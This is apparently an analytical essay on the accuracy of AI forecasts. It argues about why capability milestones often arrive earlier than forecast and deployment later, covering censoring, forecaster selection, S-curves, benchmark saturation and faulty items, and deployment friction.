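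Survival methods also require a count of the open cases, which a collection of surprising AI successes doesn't provide. Epidemiologists call data without that count truncated. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in that group who fell ill on 31 March must have died within five days, so the disease appears to kill faster than it did. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, correcting for truncation raises the estimated average time from infection to symptoms in early data from Wuhan from 3.5 days to 4.7.

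Even with a good correction, an analyst can't tell how many slow cases fall after the period covered unless they assume a shape for the whole distribution. Twenty-four AI milestones that arrived early could represent nearly all the forecasts anyone made or a small fraction of them, and the analyst can't tell which from the dates alone.

### Which AI results are exposed

Censoring affects a result when early events can enter the record before late ones. It does not affect questions that ask what value a measure will have on a fixed date, because they resolve on that date whether the value is high or low.

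| Result | What people counted | Exposed to censoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, 2022 tournament | The year of an event, which came early | Yes |
| MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, 2022 tournament | Scores on fixed dates | No |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A "yes" before the first deadline | Yes |
| 2022 survey: nine tasks early, none late | Tasks done before any median date had passed | Yes |
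| 2016 survey, checked after five and a half years | All 32 tasks, done or not | No |
| Time horizons for the end of 2026 | A record that can pass its forecast early | Partly |
| AI Digest survey and business adoption | Levels on fixed dates | No |
| State of AI Report | Yearly predictions, all graded | No |

The tournament's main result holds without the Olympiad question. The Forecasting Research Institute included that question in its averages, but it would still be open, and so left out, if AI had not won gold in 2025. Removing it raises the average probability given to the actual outcomes to only 12.2% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, both well below 50%.

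The proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be interpreted more cautiously. It was a large surprise given the panel's probabilities, but it stands out partly because it has happened, while other milestones the panel gave probabilities for are still open. The 2022 survey's count of early tasks is weak evidence by itself, but censoring can't explain the survey's forecast for poker, which AI had already mastered.

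Forecasts of time horizons are partly subject to this bias. The longest horizon on record can only rise, so a forecast for December is known to be too low as soon as the record passes it, but it can't be known to be too high until the year ends. Ajeya Cotra's January predictions are less vulnerable than most because she published a fixed list and also reported on the predictions that hadn't resolved.

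Prieto's analysis of the Metaculus tournament in which benchmark forecasts ran too low could include only questions that already had clear answers. The full set looked between six months and more than six years ahead. Most questions seem to have asked for a value on a set date, so leaving out the unresolved ones would remove long-range forecasts whatever their outcome, and wouldn't make progress look faster than it was. That bias could still affect any questions that asked when something would happen.

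Famous broken promises about self-driving cars are biased the other way, because people remember them for having failed. The 2017 list of executives' predictions that Rodney Brooks reviews is better evidence, because it was compiled before the outcomes were known. Neither censoring nor recording only the misses can explain its unbroken run of failures.

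## How the choice of forecasters and questions could produce the pattern

Executives made every prediction on the 2017 list about self-driving cars, so the failed predictions may have more to do with who made them than with deployment. Counting every forecast doesn't fix this. Capability and deployment forecasts can also cover different kinds of task or date from different years, and any of these differences could create an apparent asymmetry.

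### Sellers and bystanders

The best-known comparison of expert and lay predictions about AI rests on a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predicted dates for human-level AI and concluded that experts' dates looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had taken the column to show whether the forecaster was an expert, but it showed whether the prediction rested on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. As a result, they counted several people, including Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good, as experts in one row and non-experts in another.

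Predictions differed by the predictor's occupation. The medians below, from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, cover predictions made since 2000. The last column shows Armstrong's recount, which Grace published.

| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Share predicting it 10 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 2033 | 54% |
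| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% |

The medians come from only about 40 statements. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015), Grace suggests that people working on general intelligence may be too optimistic about their own projects, may know more than others, or may have chosen the field because they were already optimists. All three explanations fit the data. If optimism is the cause, people close to a project expect both its capabilities and its deployment too soon.

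People also give later dates when asked for a prediction than when they volunteer one. AI Impacts roughly estimates the difference at up to two decades for human-level AI. The post *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that computer scientists in the 1972 survey gave later dates than experts who had published predictions unprompted.

Self-driving cars offer a more direct comparison. In early 2018, Greentech Media reported a live poll of 300 car, energy and technology executives at a Bloomberg New Energy Finance conference on when Americans would be able to buy a fully autonomous car. Nearly three quarters said not before 2030, whereas carmakers' public statements implied about 2025. A year earlier, suppliers had said carmakers were guessing (The Truth About Cars, *Suppliers Say Automakers Are Just Guessing the Timeline for Self-Driving Cars*, 2017). The carmakers' date has passed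 without such a car, while the poll's majority could still be right. The poll was informal, but it suggests much of the error in the famous promises came from companies' public optimism.

Commercial interest doesn't always produce early dates, though. OpenAI and Anthropic gave investors revenue projections that proved too low. Working in the industry doesn't seem to make people's forecasts bolder either. In the first three waves of its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on each question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

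The heads of AI companies made much bolder forecasts than the panel about both capability and its effects. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That May he said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, whereas the panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. Comparing Amodei's forecasts about jobs with the panel's forecasts about mathematics would make capabilities appear to arrive earlier than forecast and deployment later, even if neither he nor the panel treated the two differently.

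### Tasks that are easy to check

A forecasting question needs a checkable outcome, and AI is easier to train on tasks with checkable answers. Cotra acknowledged this about her own 2026 list. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, as "clean", with quick feedback and little need to do several things at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Capability questions may therefore overrepresent the work at which AI improves fastest.

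Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because it makes forecasts too late only if forecasters fail to allow for it. Some forecasters who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified had argued that companies tune their models to do well on it. AI also missed the date that experts gave in 2016 for Angry Birds, even though the game gives players a score after every level.

It is a better explanation for surprises in mathematics. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date is very hard to predict because it needs new insight. They took its age as a hint that a solution was not close. That was sensible given mathematicians' slow progress, but the problem also had a precise statement, and a computer could check any formal proof.

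Deployment questions can be as easy to check as capability questions, since anyone with a company's accounts can verify its revenue. But a developer can train a model on thousands of mathematics problems with known answers, and can't train it directly on the decisions of future customers. A fairer set of capability questions would include tasks that need human judges, such as planning a wedding.

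### Software and machines

The divide might be between digital and physical technology rather than between capabilities and deployment. The table sorts the main cases by whether they arrived earlier or later than forecast.

| | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Often early: contest mathematics, time horizons in 2026. Exceptions: Angry Birds, StarCraft, SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | Often late: folding laundry, getting around a home. Exception: two-legged running |
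| **Deployment** | Often early since 2025: AI company revenue, business adoption in 2026. Exceptions: AI's share of code, ChatGPT's billion users | Mostly late: robotaxis. Exception: Waymo in San Francisco, years before Brooks's date |

Physical capability and digital deployment are the most useful cases because the two explanations lead to different predictions there. If forecasters mainly misjudge the step from capability to use, robots should gain skills earlier than forecast and AI software sales should come later. The opposite has been more common, which favours the digital–physical explanation. But the evidence is limited, because most of the revenue came from two companies and only a few robot skills have dated forecasts.

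Radiology is hard to classify as digital or physical work, because reading a scan is digital but part of the job is physical. Geoffrey Hinton's advice implied that demand for radiologists would collapse, but it didn't. Physical machines also aren't always slow to spread. According to Greentech Media, the mining company Rio Tinto already had driverless trucks at its Australian iron mines in 2016, and each worked about 1,000 hours more that year than a conventional truck, at 15% lower cost. This suggests that public roads are a bigger obstacle to driverless vehicles than the fact that they are physical machines, though it isn't evidence of a forecasting error.

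At the 2018 conference, Ryan Popple, head of the bus maker Proterra, was more optimistic about autonomous vehicles that rarely come near people. He thought driverless long-haul trucks might arrive within two or three years. Respondents to McKinsey's latest survey don't expect commercially viable ones until 2032.

Older forecasts give the digital–physical explanation some support. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed a 1967 list of 100 innovations that its authors thought very likely by the end of the century. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication proved correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing already had in 1967. But *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013)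 found that forecasts about robotic and autonomous technology were also more accurate than most.

Some historical evidence also supports separating capability from use. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that Americans had predicted technical changes significantly more accurately than the effects of those changes. The finding doesn't show that they expected the effects too soon, and a technology's effects include much more than how many people use it.

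### When people made the forecasts

Most of the famous robotaxi promises date from 2015 to 2019, and many of the capability forecasts that AI beat date from 2021 onwards. The promises came from an unusually hopeful period. Annie Lien, an autonomous-vehicle analyst, said at the 2018 conference that two or four years earlier most people there would have expected full autonomy by 2020. The later capability forecasts came just before or during a rapid improvement in language models.

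The pattern is weaker when the forecasts compared come from the same period. The experts surveyed in 2016 were about right on average about capabilities, while carmakers at the time expected deployment far too soon. In 2025, benchmark forecasts had mixed results and revenue forecasts were too low. The period from 2022 to early 2024 fits the full claim best, because AI scored higher on tests than forecast and American businesses adopted it more slowly than they had planned. But those businesses missed their forecasts by only about a percentage point, and different people made the test-score and adoption forecasts.

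Studies of other technologies don't show a general bias in either direction. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) analysed 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from energy to population. They were as likely to be too early as too late, and Fye and colleagues found the same for technology forecasts. Because of censoring, both results may understate how often events arrive later than forecast.

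Fye and colleagues found that shorter forecasts are more accurate, but Mullins found no difference in accuracy among forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, which allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and six on a twenty-year one.

Even a proportional measure can mislead. In 2018 Waymo expected to have 20,000 vehicles in just under five years. If it meets its current target, it will have taken nearly ten, an error of about +100%. The LEAP panel's implied median for AI help in solving a Millennium Prize Problem was about 13 years away, and it took about a year and a half, an error of about −90%. The percentages are similar, but Waymo's wait was twice as long as forecast while the panel's was about a ninth as long. An event can't come more than 100% early, but it can come any amount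 late. A fairer measure is:

log error = ln(actual wait / forecast wait)

This gives zero for a perfect forecast and treats taking twice as long and taking half as long as errors of equal size.

### Moving targets and selective memory

Whether flying cars have arrived depends on the definition. Mullins uses them as an example of a technology that existed by 2010 but had not reached ordinary consumers. Brooks predicted in 2018 that no flying car would be on general sale in the United States before 2036. He meant a vehicle that could both fly and drive on roads, and by that definition the capability hasn't arrived. Companies now use the term for electric helicopters with no wheels, and one company's chief executive told Brooks that it had sold six, for $4 million each.

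AI forecasts have the same problem. Cotra thought AI had beaten her prediction about a mathematics paper "in spirit", while Brooks declined to count Waymo's service because people sometimes help the cars. Both judgements are defensible, but scoring capability leniently and deployment strictly makes capability look early and deployment late. Stricter definitions can also make a capability look late. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* describes two AI researchers who meant different things by human-level AI. One meant a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, and the other meant a machine that can do about 80% of human jobs.

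Leaving doubters out of the record also makes forecasters as a group look too optimistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. The database that Armstrong and Sotala used included Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no", according to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*.

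Careful forecasts are also easy to forget. Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* quotes Chris Urmson, a former head of Google's self-driving project, who said in 2016 that the wait could be three years or thirty, and "honestly, it's a bit of both". His forecast has held up much better than the precise dates, but such a wide range makes a poor headline. Selective memory can't explain the results of the 2022 tournament, though, because its organisers fixed the questions in advance.

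### A fair set of questions

A better test would pair each capability with its use, and include as many physical technologies as digital ones. Here are two made-up pairs:

| | Capability question | Deployment question |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital** | When will one AI system handle 1,000 randomly chosen customer complaints as well as trained staff? | When will AI handle most complaints at half of the 100 largest retailers? |
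| **Physical** | When will one robot fold 100 random loads of hotel laundry as fast and as neatly as trained staff? | When will robots fold most of the laundry at half of the 100 largest hotel chains? |

The organisers would draw the tasks at random from a list of real work and pay human judges to check any results a computer couldn't. Executives, engineers, academics and superforecasters would all answer every question privately, giving probabilities for the same one-, three- and ten-year deadlines, with prizes for accuracy. New rounds each year would keep a single boom or slump from deciding the result.

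The organisers would settle the definitions before collecting any forecasts, and judges who hadn't seen the forecasts would apply those definitions. Mullins's study is a partial model. It used standard meanings for vague terms, a five-point rating of how much interpretation each verdict needed, and a senior analyst to check the work. Publishing both a strict and a lenient verdict would show whether the result depends on how strictly the definitions are interpreted. The analysis would include unresolved questions and compare log errors for capability and deployment within each group of forecasters.

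Such a test would need many questions. Suppose 65% of capabilities and 35% of deployments really come before their median forecast dates. The organisers would need about 43 independent questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. In practice they would need more, because one advance in AI can settle several questions at once.

LEAP comes closest to this design, because it asks the same people about capability and use. Its median expert expects autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the median superforecaster expects 8%. The median expert also expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4%. However, question wording has already caused difficulties for LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report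 after an error involving a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgements, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

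## Why capability might arrive sooner than forecasters expect

Fast progress makes capabilities arrive earlier than forecast only if forecasters didn't expect it, so any explanation for early arrivals has to include something they overlook. It should also fit the cases where progress was slower than forecast, such as the SWE-bench scores of 2025.

### The S-shaped curve

Scores on a fixed set of questions can't rise steadily for long. They stay low while nearly every question is too hard for AI systems, climb quickly once the systems can handle questions of middling difficulty, and level off when only the hardest remain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a curve of this shape to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

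score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The parameter a sets how steeply scores rise with capability, which depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. The best models' capability rose at a fairly steady 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Steady progress in capability appears as a steady rise in the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. In a made-up example, the score starts at 5% and its log-odds rise by 2 a year.

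| Year | Log-odds | Score | Straight line through the previous two scores | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 | 5% | – | – |
| 1 | −0.9 | 28% | – | – |
| 2 | 1.1 | 74% | 51% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 96% | 120% | 0.46 |

After year 1, a forecaster who draws a straight line through 5% and 28% predicts 51% for year 2 and 74% for year 3, both far too low. After year 2, the same method applied to 28% and 74% predicts an impossible 120% for year 3, and even capping the forecast at 100% leaves it too high. AI improved at the same rate throughout, but the percentage rose twice as fast as forecast in year 2 and less than half as fast as forecast in year 3.

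The forecast dates are wrong in the same way. The first line reaches 90% after 3.7 years, but the real score gets there in 2.6. The second reaches 99% after 2.5 years, but the real score takes 3.8. The same AI progress can therefore look early or late, depending on the target score and when someone made the forecast.

Forecasters make these errors only if they treat each percentage point as an equal amount of progress. The AI Digest survey results fit this pattern, since forecasts were too low on two tests that began at 24.5% and 35% and too high on one that began at 55%. The respondents' reasons fit it less well. Some who overshot on SWE-bench Verified had not assumed a straight line. They told Epoch AI and its partners that scores usually climb fast on the steep part of an S-curve, so they expected the score to get close to 90%.

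### Why knowing about the curve isn't enough

Competent forecasters already allow for an S-shaped curve. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) assumed one in its predictions for SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. In the made-up example, anyone who extends the log-odds instead of the scores predicts every later result exactly. So the curve can explain careful forecasters' errors only if something prevents them from fitting it well.

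The main obstacle is that low scores contain little information. Suppose the model answers two of the test's 40 questions correctly, or 5%, and 11 a year later. The fitted curve then predicts 73% for year 2. If the first score had been one right answer, it would predict 85%, and if it had been three, 64%. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near the bottom of them. If they are right, forecasts for a new test could be too low even with the right curve.

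The level at which benchmark scores will stop rising is also uncertain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted curves to record scores up to 2025 and estimated a ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI has since reported a score of 96% for its GPT-6 Astra model (*GPT-6 Astra*). The paper's best-fitting curve for the programming test HumanEval levelled off at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. For MMLU, an S-curve fitted the data only slightly better than a straight line, which has no ceiling.

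### The first of many

A capability milestone requires only one AI system to succeed once. Suppose five laboratories work on a problem independently, and each has a constant chance of success that gives it an average wait of five years. Each then succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, and together they succeed at a rate of:

5 × 0.2 = 1 per year

The first success therefore comes after one year on average. Each laboratory has an 18% chance of succeeding within the first year, but the chance that at least one does is 63%. A forecaster who considers only one typical laboratory and answers "five years" will be four years too late on average.

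Experiments suggest that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several attempts will succeed. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets. One was on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag in which one marble in ten was red, which has a 52% chance. Most people preferred to bet on a single draw from a bag that was half red. A common explanation is that people start from the low chance of success on one try and don't raise it enough. The experiment gives little evidence of how large this bias is in real forecasts, and AI laboratories' chances of success are much less independent of one another than marble draws are.

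The four-year error also depends on assuming that each laboratory has a constant chance of success. If each laboratory's date instead followed a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of one year, the first success would come after 3.8 years on average. If all five laboratories always succeeded at the same moment, the average would be five years.

Real AI systems are closer to that last case than to independence. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports the results of running GPT-5 on the same mathematics problems 32 times. GPT-5 solved 29% of them on a typical run and 46% at least once. If every run had an independent 29% chance on every problem, 32 runs would have solved practically all of them. Adding many runs of other models, including Google's, raised the total only to 57%. Of the 165 problems that any model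 solved, 140 were solved in at least two of the six groups of runs. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, which solved 14 problems that no other system did.

The leading companies are also only months apart. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 capability units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows a similar convergence in ratings based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. The top four companies were within 25 points of one another in March 2026, compared with about 97 a year earlier. If the leader is only a few months ahead, a forecaster who overlooks it will be wrong by months rather than years. The error may be larger for open mathematical problems, where many people try different approaches and a single proof is enough.

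### Training for tests and checkable answers

Once a test becomes popular, companies have a reason to train for it. They can collect similar problems, practise on them and adjust the software around the model. A forecaster who extends a trend from before then overlooks this effort. Ho and colleagues found some evidence of specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their general capability on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

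Companies can improve AI models fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easy for code and mathematics, and much harder when success is vague or takes months to become clear. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics.

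Progress on work that needs judgement has been less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Forecasters who don't distinguish such work from verifiable tasks could expect too little progress on mathematics and too much on research judgement.

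Forecasters who rely on a long history can also be wrong when training methods change. Cotra's January forecast of METR's 50% time horizon relied mainly on the trend since 2019. The next table extends five trends from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* over the about 400 days between the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and the end of 2026.

| Data used | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
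| Original tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
| Original tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | 61 hours |
| Revised tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 44 hours |
| Revised tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 122 hours |

Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, and by November the best public models had reached about a working week. She erred mainly by giving too much weight to the years before 2024. But the newest data weren't a reliable guide either, since the last row looks much too high. METR also published the revised figures two weeks after her forecast. The revision made measured growth since 2023 about 20% faster, mostly because METR changed the tasks.

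She also had some reason to expect a slowdown. Much of the growth in horizons since 2023 came as models moved through tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which Fithian found about equally hard for AI. Progress beyond that range should have been harder, but horizons kept doubling about as fast.

### Sudden jumps

Forecasts made by extrapolating a trend can't account for a new method. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 25.2%, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. That is a gain of 2.8 in log-odds, or almost a year and a half of progress in the made-up example.

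Part of the jump came from how OpenAI ran the test. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that o3 scored only about 10% on Epoch AI's first independent test. Epoch AI suggested, in a statement quoted by BusinessGhana, that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing time or a different set of problems. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that the company commissioned 300 problems that form its core, and that contributors and the public had not been clearly told this. Even at 10%, o3's score was five times the previous record.

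A larger jump came in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. When ARC Prize launched the test on 25 March, frontier AI scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning between moves.

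With the second kind of software, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The test's designers had expected AI to need more moves than people even when it solved a game. A curve fitted to scores below 1% would also have been almost useless for predicting this result.

Rare jumps don't make most short forecasts too low. Suppose a breakthrough has a 20% chance of happening each year. A one-year forecast that ignores breakthroughs will be about right in four years out of five and far too low in the fifth. Over five years, the chance of at least one breakthrough is:

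1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

A five-year forecast that ignores them will therefore usually be too low. The arithmetic is the same as in the first-of-many effect, with years in place of laboratories. This could help explain why forecasters in the 2022 tournament did badly at predicting test results several years ahead, while one-year forecasts for 2025 were reasonably accurate.

### How long benchmarks last

Forecasters may also assume that a test built to be hard will stay hard. Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers designed to be difficult for AI, saw the best scores rise by 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the statistical error in that gap:

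saturation index = e^(−(gap / error)²)

Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as highly saturated if its index was at least 0.7. To stop huge tests from dominating the results, they calculated the error using the square root of the number of questions. A test with 10,000 questions, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 90% is treated as if it had 100 questions, which gives an error of 4 points and an index of 0.78. Counting all 10,000 questions gives an error of 0.4 points and an index near zero, which means the test could still separate the models. The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on this choice, although the order of the benchmarks changes little.

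By this measure, 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private did not clearly prevent saturation either, though only four benchmarks did so. The data cover mostly well-known benchmarks at a single point in time, so they can't show how long each one took to saturate. Still, a forecaster who expects a new benchmark to separate the best models for five years is taking a considerable risk.

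### Faulty questions

Errors in a test can lower the highest achievable score, which makes forecasts near the maximum too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the problem description, and others checked for features that the description did not specify.

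That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, compared with the 5% to 10% Epoch AI had thought likely. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty ones would score about 84%, which makes the final score of about 81% less surprising and the median forecast of 88% harder to reach.

Correcting a test can make progress look sudden. In October 2025, Epoch AI used 10% as a cautious estimate of the share of FrontierMath problems that were faulty. In June 2026, it corrected or removed 42% of the benchmark's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Among the 50 hardest problems, it corrected twelve and removed seven.

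Before the correction, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of those 48 hardest problems (31%), a record at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. On the corrected set, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. If none of GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 solutions were to faulty problems, it had already solved about half of the sound ones, so the true improvement would be smaller than the rise from 31% suggests, though still very large. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems that remain.

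Graders make mistakes as well. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) compared two AI graders of mathematics answers and found that the choice of grader changed both the scores and the order of the models. People checked a sample of sound questions on which the graders disagreed and found that one grader, Omni-Judge, was wrong on 96.4% of them. The graders disagreed more often on harder problems, which matter most once scores are high.

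Reported rates of faulty test questions also need careful reading. Stanford HAI reports that 42% of the questions on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, are invalid. But it labels the figure "Precision@50" in its chart, which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that proved faulty, so the rate for the whole test is probably much lower.

### When scores rise faster than ability

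A model can also reach a target score early without having the ability the test was meant to measure. OpenAI found that every model it tested, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the problem didn't describe but that appeared in the software's later release notes. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because it thinks they increasingly reflect how much of the test a model saw in training.

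In such cases a forecast of the score may be too low while a forecast of programming ability is about right. Naam's comparison of time horizons with work inside OpenAI and Google raises the same doubt on a larger scale. This doubt doesn't make the score forecasts any more accurate, but it makes the scores weaker evidence that AI itself is ahead of schedule.

OpenAI's hacking tests suggest that inflated scores and real gains can occur together. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI also built a version from flaws dating from June to August 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. Astra scored 39% on that version and Sol scored 5.5%. Both models may have scored lower because the newer flaws are harder, and OpenAI ran both tests itself.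 But Astra's score on the newer flaws was about seven times Sol's, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain that gap.

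## Why deployment might take longer than forecasters expect

Deployment friction is anything that delays the use of a working technology. It makes deployment later than forecast only when forecasters overlook or underestimate it. Most people who follow technology know that adoption takes time, so to explain late deployment we have to identify what they still get wrong.

### Brooks's four time scales

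Forecasters may be confusing research with deployment, a mistake Brooks complained about in 2018. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, August 2026) describes four processes that run at very different rates.

| Process | Brooks's estimate | His example |
|---|---|---|
| From a research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks: first model in 1943, breakthrough in labelling images in 2012 |
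| Hype | Months | Adverts for "AI agents" on San Francisco buses: none in mid-2025, nearly everywhere a year later |
| From a well-engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux: begun in 1991, adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in the home, container shipping |

Brooks writes that once a technology works in the laboratory, researchers often produce a major improvement every six months or so. People who watch this happen then expect businesses to change just as quickly. That would produce the error the second premise describes, because forecasters would be using the speed of laboratory progress to predict how fast businesses change.

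Brooks's estimates are less convincing than his distinction. 2012 is a poor date for the mass adoption of Linux, because Microsoft sold a rival product and was always likely to adopt Linux late. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different mistake". He may be right about how long businesses take to reorganise around new software, but twenty years is too long an estimate for software to reach a mass audience, since ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in little more than three.

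Some of the delays Brooks describes in *Deployment at scale takes decades* come before deployment. In 1985, he and two French researchers independently presented a method that lets a robot recognise a place it has already visited and correct its map of the route in between. The method took about thirty years to become practical, but for the first twenty, hundreds of researchers were still trying to make it work well. A forecaster who expected robots to use it by 1990 would have been wrong about when the capability would arrive, as well as when it would be deployed.

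### *AI as Normal Technology*

The best-known account of slow AI adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 paper by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity but to take decades to change the economy. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people and firms decide whether to adopt them. Use then spreads through society, a stage that may require new laws, norms and forms of organisation. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the four stages with language models, an AI code editor, individuals who use it to make simple apps, and software tailored to each person.

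"AI as Normal Technology" draws its main evidence from decisions with serious consequences. It cites a review of about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, including criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to understand, which makes them harder to test for every situation that might arise. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases when it was put into use.

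They also argue that the need for real-world testing limits how fast AI can learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, and safety limited how much testing could grow from one round to the next, so learning took over two decades. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra describes two delays, one from waiting for the data and another from people's reluctance to be test subjects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a further assumption, that each wave of progress must wait until people have deployed the last one. If that assumption is right, slow deployment also delays capabilities, and forecasters who overlook this will expect both too soon.

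The strongest reply is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published later in 2025. It argues that the most aggressive adopters determine the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Doctors could use ChatGPT on their own phones without a hospital committee's approval, and one study found that 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the speed limit on learning. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades only because AI learned inefficiently from its data, and that could change.

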